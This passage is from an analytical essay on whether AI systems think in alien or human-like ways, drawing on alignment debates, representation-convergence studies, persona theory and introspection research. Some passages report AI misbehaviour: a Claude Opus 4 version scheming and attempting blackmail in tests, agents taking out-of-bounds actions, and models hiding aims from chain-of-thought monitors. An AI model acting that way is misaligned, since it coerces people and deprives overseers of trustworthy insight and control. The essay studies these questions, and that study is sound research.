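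The restated argument is better because it doesn't depend on how gradient descent samples. But language models are trained on data full of human culture, so the argument mostly shifts the disagreement to whether they lack that source.

The addition networks are a problem for both sides. Training repeatedly led them to the circular method, so it clearly has a strong bias towards some methods over others, as Pope would expect. But no pupil adds that way. A bias towards simplicity favours whatever is simple for the network, given the form of its inputs, and that may not be what is simple for us. However, these networks weren't trained on any human writing, so we can't use them to judge how much difference such writing makes.

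Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, also thinks that the space of possible intelligences is large and that animals occupy only a small part of it because of the pressures that shaped them. Natural selection gave animals fear, anger, and strong drives for self-preservation, power and status. An AI shaped by different pressures might be alien partly because it lacks those drives, which would be good news. But Bensinger locates the danger in the plans themselves, since acquiring resources helps a plan succeed whether or not the planner enjoys having power. If so, evolved drives aren't what makes a planner dangerous, and a system could be alien in many ways that don't affect the risk.

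### Can a system predict people without resembling them?

The obvious objection is that large language models (LLMs) learn from people. Jacob Cannell, for one, holds that they are not alien at all. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of their supplement. They ask the reader to imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. They argue that she would not become drunk herself. If she did, her thinking would get sloppy and she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, so anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would learn to avoid changes that made her drunk.

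They argue that a language model is in a similar position, because its training rewards it for predicting each next word from everything that came before, across an enormous number of writers. A model that learned to predict accounts of drug trips by distorting its own processing would predict them badly, and might, for example, predict that an English speaker will switch to Chinese.

They also explain why people sometimes predict each other by imitation. To guess how Alice will act when she is angry, I can let myself get a little angry and notice what I feel like doing. This works because Alice and I have the same basic brain structure. A language model begins training with nothing in common with Alice, so it can't use this shortcut. Bensinger had made the related point that nobody has to be a cloud to model clouds well.

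The actress shows that a predictor need not share the temporary states of the people it predicts, but she is a poor example of an alien mind. She speaks the same language as the drunks, has the same concepts of friendship and money, and has probably been drunk herself, which is surely a large part of why she predicts them so well. If language models were like her, they would be human-like in most of the ways that matter for understanding them. The cloud is a better comparison for Bensinger's purposes, but a forecaster can predict rain without following an argument, whereas being able to do a proof helps in predicting its next line.

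*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* examines the book's argument and doubts the premise of alien motivation for a similar reason. Developers first train models on a huge amount of human material, which plausibly gives the models many human-like representations, including an early grasp of what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness". Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still say that understanding honesty is different from caring about it.

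They also point out that developers now go beyond training models to predict. A developer might give a model sixteen tries at a maths problem, have it write out its reasoning each time (a "chain of thought"), and then adjust the weights to make the most successful reasoning more likely. In their view, such training can push a system towards thoughts that no human could think. One reader objected that if all sixteen attempts resemble human writing, the best of them will too. That's true of a single round, but each round starts where the last one ended, so small departures from human habits can accumulate if they improve the score. The example doesn't establish whether they would accumulate into something no human could think.

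### Evidence from very small systems

The debate so far has been about what training is likely to produce. In two studies, a search for good performance produced systems small enough to draw, so people could see the results.

The first is *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), in which the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram looks for the simplest systems that can still learn. Some of these use cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells. At each step, a rule sets every cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. Wolfram allowed a different rule at each position in a grid, so learning meant choosing those rules. He set a goal, such as a pattern that dies out after an exact number of steps, then repeatedly changed one choice at random and kept the change if the result was no worse.

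These systems learned even though they had no finely adjustable weights. When Wolfram drew the successful ones cell by cell, he could see everything they did but couldn't find a design in it. They happened to work, and different runs arrived at different solutions. He connects this with what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that the outcome of some processes can't be found any faster than by running every step. He compares learning to building a wall from rough stones that happen to fit together, rather than from bricks.

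If large networks are like Wolfram's models, they would have no short explanation in any vocabulary, which is a worse problem than an unfamiliar vocabulary. But failing to find a design doesn't prove that there isn't one. Networks that multiply modulo 113 also looked patternless until someone examined them with the right set of waves. The goal also matters, because there is little theory to discover about making a pattern die out after a given number of steps, whereas modular addition has plenty, and networks found some of it. Wolfram's models establish that blind search can reach solutions that look like accidents, but not how often gradient descent on structured data does so.

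The other study makes a more direct comparison. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that networks represent the world better as developers make them larger. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if information about one thing is scattered in separate, redundant pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another.

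They tested this on pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the software bred variations on them. A small network generated each image by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. After many generations, visitors had arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple, although nobody had set out to make them. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks, with the same layout as the evolved ones, to draw the same pictures. The trained networks' pictures were almost identical to the originals.

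The researchers compared the insides of the two networks by plotting how strongly each unit responded at every point of the image, which gave a small picture for each unit. In the evolved skull network, many of these pictures showed orderly parts of a face. Changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, the pictures were patchy, and changing a weight warped the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any particular feature.

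This is good evidence that networks can perform equally well yet be organised very differently. It is much stronger than evidence from a strange network alone, because the researchers had a neater one to compare it with. But the two sets of networks differed in more than the use of gradient descent. The evolved networks started simple and had no fixed target, and people chose what appealed to them at every stage. Any of these differences might explain why the evolved networks were neater.

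The task also did not encourage the trained networks to represent parts separately. Each had to reproduce one picture, in which the mouth never moves. Representing the mouth as a separate part helps only if the training data includes mouths that open, or the same mouth on different faces. Large image and language models are trained on data full of such variation. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fracture may nonetheless limit how well large models generalise and how creative they can be, but the skull results can't establish that. Larger models have more varied data, which should encourage reusable parts, but also more room for redundant ones.

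A later paper, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), builds on the hypothesis. It distinguishes representations that agree on all observed data from those that also agree about what would happen if somebody intervened. Good scores on every ordinary test therefore wouldn't rule out fracture, because a network might get them and still misrepresent how the parts of a situation depend on each other. The paper supports this with analysis and doesn't add another experiment.

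Even if fracture turned out to be common, it would not show that learned systems think in alien ways. A fractured system could still be understandable, just as people can still read the documents in a messy filing system that keeps three incomplete copies of each one.

### From strange methods to strange aims

The argument that learned systems are dangerous depends mostly on the step from unfamiliar methods to unfamiliar aims, and small systems provide the least evidence for that step. The addition network, for example, has a strange method but no aims. Nor does human-like thinking make aims visible, since a con artist thinks much as his victims do and can still hide his aims from them.

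Yudkowsky makes a separate argument about aims in item 21 of his list. He argues that if a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects it, but nothing comparable corrects an aim that fits the training cases and would have terrible results elsewhere. His usual example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented contraception. If he is right, systems could have a picture of the world much like ours and quite different aims, so this argument could hold even if item 33 were false.

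Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu dispute the comparison with evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Evolution can only alter a genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. They think this makes it more like a child's learning, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but adjusting every weight doesn't guarantee control over which aim the weights produce, because each adjustment still depends on the system's outputs. If two aims lead to the same outputs throughout training, gradient descent can favor the better one only through whatever general biases it has.

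Yudkowsky and Soares argue that models misbehave just as one would expect if they had alien drives that usually coincide with helpfulness. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six kinds of examples, including an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and attempted blackmail in tests, a version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are thoroughly human, so the list, if anything, supports a theory of human drives.

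I think they are right about most of those six, but the same page has stranger examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box, apparently to protect them. Conversations between models drifted into gibberish, and GPT-5 wrote awful prose that other models praised. It's hard to call these behaviors distinctly human, or to see an aim in the gibberish. The authors also allow that a chatbot that feeds a delusion six hours into a conversation may in some sense have lost access to the knowledge, which it states elsewhere, that doing so is harmful.

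Pachocki gives a more recent example. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of bounds and against the spirit of their training. A person who respected the rule for the usual reasons would probably have seen that those actions were wrong too. Pachocki treats this as a failure to generalise, which can happen without any hidden aim.

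An unfamiliar method of thinking makes the danger harder to detect. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' chains of thought. It tries not to reward or punish what the reasoning contains, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to disguise it. This policy rests on the same concern as Yudkowsky's item 27, that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts the detector misses. Pachocki reports that reading chains of thought is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

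Other companies have similar worries. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Google DeepMind uses interpretability tools to look for differences between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests safety methods, wrote that auditing models for bad aims "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques. All of this supports the claim that a system could hide unfamiliar aims, but we can't tell from it how likely a system is to have them.

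### Is the thesis testable?

Barnett and colleagues complain more broadly that nothing could count against the book's thesis. They say that millions of people use AI every day in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call such behaviour noisy evidence, because developers repeatedly trained the models to seem friendly. The critics answer that one could say the same about anybody. A colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without a particular reason. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave well, and then declared that their theory had allowed for it all along.

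The critics have a stake in this. Their essay acknowledges in its first line that they run Mechanize, a company whose work other people say will help destroy the world. Still, they are right that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as evidence for their view while discounting good behaviour as a performance.

Some of that asymmetry is justified. A system trained to appear friendly will do so whether its aims are good or bad, so its friendliness is weak evidence of good aims. A lapse is stronger evidence, because it happened despite the training. The comparison with the colleague is also incomplete, because we know a great deal about why people bake for each other, and nobody adjusted the colleague's brain to make him bring biscuits. But a theory that discounts good behaviour should specify what else would count against it, and the supplement is much clearer about what would support the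 theory.

The prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone is difficult to test, because a proper test would require building it. The critics accept that they can't demand this, and ask only for predictions about earlier systems. Item 33 is easier to test because it implies that the contents of existing models would translate badly into human concepts. Researchers can look for familiar concepts in a model's activations, alter them, and see whether the behaviour changes as it should if the translation is right. They can also compare the activations with those of separately trained models and with recordings from human brains.

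## The case that learned systems come to resemble human minds

Cannell and Pope expect such comparisons to find a great deal in common, and not only because language models learn from human writing.

### Why networks and brains might converge

Part of their argument is that brains and language models learn in the same way. A brain constantly predicts what it will see and hear next and learns from its mistakes, and a language model does this with words. Both also learn, to a smaller extent, from reward. Pope doesn't think this is a coincidence. AI researchers tried many other approaches, including networks that edit their own weights, networks that train other networks, and simulated evolution, but mostly these didn't work very well. If evolution and engineers arrived separately at the same method, there are probably few methods that work.

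Engineers weren't quite as independent as this suggests. Huh, Cheung and colleagues concede in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that AI researchers often want systems that reason and perform like people, and that this goal alone could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Cannell adds that physics allows only a narrow range of efficient solutions. Dolphins and sharks have similar shapes, although their ancestors didn't, because few shapes move easily through water. His best example from the brain is early vision. Cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and networks trained on photographs learn similar edge detectors in their first layers. But a method can be efficient for a network even if people don't use it, as the addition networks showed.

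The last part of the argument applies only to systems trained on human data. Cannell holds that training on internet text amounts to distilling human minds. If so, it hardly matters how many kinds of mind unlike ours are possible, because developers are copying the human kind. He claims this view correctly predicted that language models would share human weaknesses, such as susceptibility to flattery and trouble with multiplication.

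One reader replied that a model trained to predict what people write must also predict their errors, so reproducing an error doesn't show that the same process caused it. Another pointed out that certain odd strings of text make language models behave in ways that no person would. He compared the models to a realistic statue with the warts painted on. Trouble with long multiplication is also weak evidence of resemblance, because any system that has to answer without writing down its working is likely to struggle with it.

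Pope also objects to Yudkowsky's picture of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny region. He says real data in spaces with many dimensions nearly always lie along thin, tangled strands with vast gaps between them, and he expects the same of the minds that people could soon build. He cites work in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks and the combined network still worked. In another study, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. These results suggest that networks with similar designs and data end up much alike. Neither compares networks with people, so the claim that networks also end up like us depends on the human data.

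### Do shared training aims produce shared concepts?

Cannell defended this view against a user called dxu in the comments on Bensinger's essay. He argued that language models and brains learn very similar internal models because they learn from basically the same data with similar aims, and because both approximate Bayesian inference, the ideal rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

dxu answered that this proves too much. Imagine a machine with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. (Theorists call an agent built this way AIXI.) It could have the same data and the same aim as a person, and its Bayesian inference would be perfect, but we couldn't conclude that it thinks like one.

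Cannell said that such a machine would recreate human brains, because its explanation of human text would include the people who wrote it. dxu replied that this is obviously not how people represent each other. A simulated human inside a system also doesn't necessarily write the system's plans.

dxu is right that the same data and aims aren't enough. The example is less damaging to Cannell's point about efficiency, because a machine with unlimited computing power has no need to be efficient. But this leaves Cannell relying on the claim that few efficient solutions exist, which nobody in the exchange established.

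dxu then said that someone would have to examine the systems' internal representations and check that they match human ones. Cannell replied that researchers had been doing so for over a decade, and gave the example of early vision. For dxu, a shared way of encoding edges was beside the point. What matters is whether a model's concepts have counterparts in human thought, since those are what it would make plans with.

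Cannell thinks that AI resembling human minds removes the worry about alien thoughts but does not solve alignment, because people are not aligned by default with each other or with humanity in general. Two AIXI agents could have the same model of the world and still kill each other over different goals. He is more hopeful about language models because the human thought they copy includes value judgements, so developers can influence a model's values by choosing its training data.

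Kokotajlo asked Cannell whether extraterrestrials clever enough to build an industrial civilisation would be more alien than a language model. Cannell said that they obviously would. Kokotajlo then supposed that humans had raised them from childhood in an orphanage on Earth, with television, video games and the internet. Cannell thought they would then be mostly earthlings in alien bodies, provided their brains were similar in size to human brains and had evolved in a roughly parallel way. Kokotajlo thought that even extraterrestrials raised elsewhere would be less alien than language models. Much of the disagreement is about whether culture or biology does more to make a mind human, since a language model has absorbed an enormous amount of human culture but has no biology.

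### Agreement between separately trained networks

Researchers have since made many comparisons of the kind dxu asked for, though mostly between networks. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a good model of either should end up representing that world.

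Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking which items produce similar activations in each. The activations can't be compared number by number across networks, because the networks may have different numbers of them and their order is arbitrary. Suppose an image network processes a thousand photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each photograph, the researchers list the ten others with the closest activations, then do the same for its caption. If the two lists for a harbour scene share three entries, the scene scores 0.3. The overall score is the average over all the photographs.

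"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks with varied designs, aims and training data. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images more similarly than those that did badly. The paper also compared image networks with language models, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the image networks. It suggests that this happens because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best one and are more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

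The highest score between a language network and a vision network was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. On average, the two networks shared 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours they listed for each item. Unrelated networks choosing from about a thousand items would share about 0.1. The agreement is far better than chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours differ. Some of the gap probably exists because captions leave out details, since more detailed captions raised the score. Some of it may be permanent, as Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in free speech.

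Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. Many similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of activations per layer. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the best match will be higher even if all the matches are accidental.

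They corrected for both by shuffling the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and set a threshold that only about 5% of the accidental scores exceeded. They set scores below it to zero and rescaled the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. For example, if the threshold is 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

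Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. One common measure compares the entire pattern of similarities among all the items. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction, but 0.45 afterwards. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. The researchers named their weaker hypothesis after Aristotle, Plato's student.

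A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so the paper's claim that global convergence "largely disappears" is a little strong. These correlations also measure how steadily agreement rises with ability, not how much agreement there is.

A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), also used 204 pairs of models but required them to match on how similar two items are as well as on which items are linked. With a wide margin for differences in similarity, larger image networks generally aligned better with language models on both a local and a global measure. As the margin narrowed, agreement weakened on both. The networks may therefore share a rough structure, at small and large scales, but not the exact similarities between items.

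Philosophers have raised a different problem, which they call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activations appears for dogs and also for wolves in bad light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent a category that includes dogs and dimly lit wolves. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how activations vary together can't solve this problem, and so can't establish that networks represent the same reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the appeal to Plato. In Huh and colleagues' mathematics, the underlying reality is a sequence of events. Events are not representations, so representations can't converge on them.

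Networks might come to resemble each other without resembling human minds. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two networks could converge on a distinction that humans have no concept for. The addition networks are a modest example, because separate training runs produced the same unfamiliar use of circles.

### Comparisons with people

Colour provides one of the clearest comparisons with human judgement. Researchers can arrange colours so that the distances between them reflect how different they look to people. Huh and colleagues repeated an earlier study by Abdou and colleagues, arranging colours by how language models represent the words for them. The result closely matched the human arrangement, although the models had learned from text alone. Abdou and colleagues had also found that larger models matched better. Huh and colleagues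 got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur near each other in photographs.

It is impressive that a system could learn the layout of colours without seeing any, but people who see the same colours don't all sort them into the same concepts. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian speakers have to choose between a word for lighter blue and one for darker blue, while English speakers can say "blue" for both. So a system that matches people on how similar colours are may still not share their concepts. Colour is also an unusually simple case, and the result may not carry over to ideas like promising or fairness.

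Comparisons with brains usually start with recordings of people looking at pictures or listening to speech. Researchers fit a formula that predicts the recordings from a network's activations, then test it on new pictures or sentences. Huh and colleagues review a decade of this work and conclude that networks align substantially with brains. The researchers they cite disagree about why. Yamins and colleagues (2014) emphasised performance on tasks that the visual system evolved to do, such as recognising objects. Conwell and colleagues (2022) found that the training data mattered a great deal, and Antonello and Huth (2024) proposed that the match depends less on any particular task than on how general the representations are. If Antonello and Huth are right, a match with the brain is poor evidence for Cannell and Pope's claim that the brain learns by prediction.

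The formulas also have the weakness that Gröger and colleagues found in comparisons between networks. A network may supply thousands of activations, which gives a formula many ways to fit a limited number of recordings. Gröger and colleagues cite research showing that this can inflate the scores and keep them from identifying brain-like networks, and that the choice of measure can change which network seems closest to the brain. In the same thread, Cannell says that language models learn "the same internal representations as linguistic cortex", a much stronger claim than this kind of evidence can support.

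*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a better test from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and models approach the same representation of the world, then whatever pushes models towards it should also make them more like brains. Such a trend would be stronger evidence than one high score. However, larger models give the formula more activations to use, so the trend would be weak evidence unless it persisted after a correction like Gröger and colleagues'.

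A network may also be human-like in some parts and alien in others. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that the features shared by independently trained networks are the most likely to match human brain activity, while features found in only one network need not match anything in us.

### A human character, or something playing one

A language model could also behave like a person without having a brain-like network. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how this could result from the two stages of a chatbot's training. In pretraining, the model learns to continue all kinds of text. To continue a detective story or an angry review, it has to predict what the detective or the reviewer would say next, so it learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers draw out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refine it. On this view,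 users are interacting with the Assistant character, and the best way to predict what it will do is to think about its psychology.

If Claude is a character drawn from human writing, that would explain some behaviour that probably nobody trained deliberately. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once told the company's employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Such a claim would be ordinary from a character like that, though it is odd from software.

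The claim is narrower than Cannell's because it requires only the character to resemble a person, not the network that produces it. The same network can also produce fictional aliens and talking dogs.

The rival view is that the network has aims of its own and is only playing a role. People call this the Shoggoth view, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and often draw the monster with a smiling mask. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Marks and colleagues place this view at one end of a range of possibilities and accept that such an agent's psychology might be "alien or inscrutable".

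Yudkowsky and Soares's actress, who predicts what drunks will do without getting drunk, belongs near that end because she has goals of her own apart from the role. The persona selection model has no such actress. The forum version of *The persona selection model* describes a "simulation engine" that only tries to simulate what the Assistant would probably do and doesn't control the Assistant for its own ends.

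Conversations with a chatbot can't easily settle this, because a model that plays a character well enough will sound the same whatever is behind the character. A more informative test would be to have one model play very different characters and see whether they all nudge events towards the same outcome. If a villain and a saint both did so, it would be hard to explain without something behind both characters. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is and want to study how far it depends on a model's size and training. The account is most plausible for a model that has mostly learned to imitate text. The more a developer rewards results instead, the less reason there is to expect everything the model does to come from a character it learned in pretraining.

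Based on the model, they also advise developers to reason about AI systems in human terms and to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. If the Shoggoth view is right, reasoning in human terms would mislead developers, because they would be studying the persona rather than the system that produces it.

### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that the way a language model organises its processing resembles global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes some information consciously accessible. Most of what a brain does is automatic, such as keeping us upright and turning marks on a page into words. At any moment, a small part of what it is processing becomes widely available, so we can talk about it, reason with it and put it to new uses. The theory calls this shared store the workspace.

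In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens uses this to estimate how a pattern of activations affects the words the model produces later, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern generally makes the word "spider" more likely later on, the model is ready to put that pattern into words, even if it never outputs "spider" in the current conversation.

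The researchers call the set of all such patterns J-space. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary on a neuroscience blog, reports that they found J-space had all five of the workspace properties they examined. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates it in a band of the model's middle layers. Pierucci and colleagues describe it as one part of the model's internal activity, distinct from the broader system of representations.

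Dehaene and Naccache developed the brain theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, so they are well placed to judge the comparison, but they weren't entirely outsiders. Anthropic invited their commentary, and they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was under way, which led to some further experiments. They may also be quicker than others to see their own theory at work in a new place.

One of the parallels is partly a result of the method. The lens selects patterns by their effect on words, so we should expect the model to be able to report them. It is stronger evidence of a resemblance if the same patterns also take part in reasoning and serve many purposes, because the lens doesn't select for that. The lens also labels the patterns with human words, so J-space would look fairly familiar in any case. We learn much less from it about the activity outside J-space, where anything untranslatable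 would most likely be.

The finding also concerns access to information rather than experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the research for programmers, concludes that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Finding a concept and finding that the network uses it

Much of the evidence for human concepts in networks comes from probes. To look for the concept of a question, a researcher collects activations from sentences that are questions and sentences that aren't, then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a till receipt shows the time of purchase, but the till doesn't need the time to work out the total.

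In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it must change how the concept affects the network's answers.

He finds that some well-known evidence fails one or both. In a study of image networks, researchers matched individual units with things people had outlined in pictures, such as aeroplanes. They counted a match if the area that activated the unit and the outlined area overlapped by just 4% of their combined area. The best examples shown reached only 30%. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "aeroplane". When researchers later removed units, accuracy on the relevant category usually fell by only about 8%, though in one extreme case it fell by half. Freiesleben and König (2023), in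 *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, say that removing a supposed wing detector from a bird classifier makes little or no difference to how it classifies birds with different wings.

They add that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and that training doesn't impose this need on networks. That is a good point about image classifiers but a weaker one about language models, which learn almost entirely from communication.

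The objection is also strongest against single units, but much recent research looks for directions across many units and then alters them. Pierucci and colleagues describe a study by Arditi and colleagues that found a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing it made a model refuse much less, and adding it made the model refuse more. These results seem to satisfy both of Freiesleben's conditions.

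Even after a successful test of this kind, we may not know exactly which concept has been found. Freiesleben gives the example of a set of pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange things. A direction that separates the pictures of basketballs from the others might represent basketballs or orange, and altering it wouldn't necessarily reveal which.

Pierucci and colleagues raise the broader problem that most of these methods begin with a concept a researcher already has. These methods are good at finding the concepts a network shares with us but can't measure how many it doesn't share. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both kinds. An image network might recognise sweaters partly by a typical texture, which is a reliable sign of a sweater but not one that people use.

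Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that most of the possible ways of dividing up a continuous space of activations have no human description. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could be put in a numbered list, but there are too many possible divisions for any such list. The argument is correct, but it doesn't establish whether trained networks use any of the indescribable divisions, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle that.

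### The level at which the resemblance holds

Most of the evidence for resemblance so far concerns representations, which are one half of Marr's middle level. Capable networks increasingly represent the same things as similar, and for colour these similarities largely match human judgements. At least one language model also seems to keep some information available for report and general use, as our brains do. None of these findings depends on a similarity in physical parts. At the top level, a chatbot and a person may answer the same question equally well, but the model's pretraining task is to assign probabilities to the next word, which is a poor description of what a person does when asked for directions.

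Researchers have much less evidence about the steps, the other half of the middle level, and similarity measures aren't well suited to providing it. Suppose two addition networks each use a single circle, one with frequency 14 and the other with frequency 35. The first puts 0 next to 8, and the second puts 0 next to 42. A nearest-neighbour test would rate them as dissimilar, although both could be following exactly the same procedure. Two networks with the same frequency would match perfectly on the test even if one added angles and the other averaged positions.

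## The case that human thinking is an equally strange mechanism

To compare a network's steps with a person's, researchers need to know the person's steps, but people are less able to describe these than they expect. A woman who adds 8 and 7 may remember thinking that 8 and 2 make 10, with 5 left over. She does not experience the signals passing between her brain cells, and she would not recognise a printed record of them as a sum.

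The parity argument begins with the observation that people know their own thinking only through introspection. The mechanism underneath would look as foreign to them as a network's weights do. Yet hardly anyone distrusts people for that reason, which suggests it is a poor reason to distrust networks.

The argument that human thinking is equally strange holds only if introspection misses much of how people think and what it misses is strange. Evidence for one of these claims isn't automatically evidence for the other. People can't feel their kidneys working, for example, but a kidney is a filter, which is a familiar kind of mechanism.

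### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position might have influenced their choice, nearly everyone said no.

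The same article describes an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Most said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may have been guessing. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that this had helped and the real hint hadn't.

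Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, so they are right when the real cause is plausible. In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs well but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's remark that words only trace our thoughts, since a network that learned from such explanations would learn what people believe caused their choices.

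Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would influence the answers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests the wrong thing, because position is a cause of the decision but not part of the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and picked the pair that seemed finest, without knowing why it seemed finest. The distinction is fair, but it defends introspection by narrowing what introspection is supposed to detect. The parity argument depends only on the claim that much of what produces a choice lies outside introspection.

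Later research has upheld some of this. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article's legacy mixed, because researchers cite it constantly but no experimental programme has continued its work. In an earlier experiment, the team asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

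*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people were much better informed about themselves. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films. The options differed in nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. The researchers fitted models to the choices to estimate the weights and shortcuts people had actually used. For homes, the reported and fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and for films it was 0.57. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly when they were excluded.

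Other participants saw all of someone's choices and earned money for describing that person's reasons accurately. They did worse than the choosers themselves, which suggests that the choosers weren't simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

People seem better at saying what mattered to them in a choice than at saying how they made it. The standardised link between reported and fitted weights was between 0.52 and 0.74, but for shortcuts it was only 0.22 to 0.27. Some of this difference may arise because shortcuts are harder to infer from a set of choices, but the result still suggests that people have limited knowledge of the steps they follow, and a comparison with networks depends on those steps.

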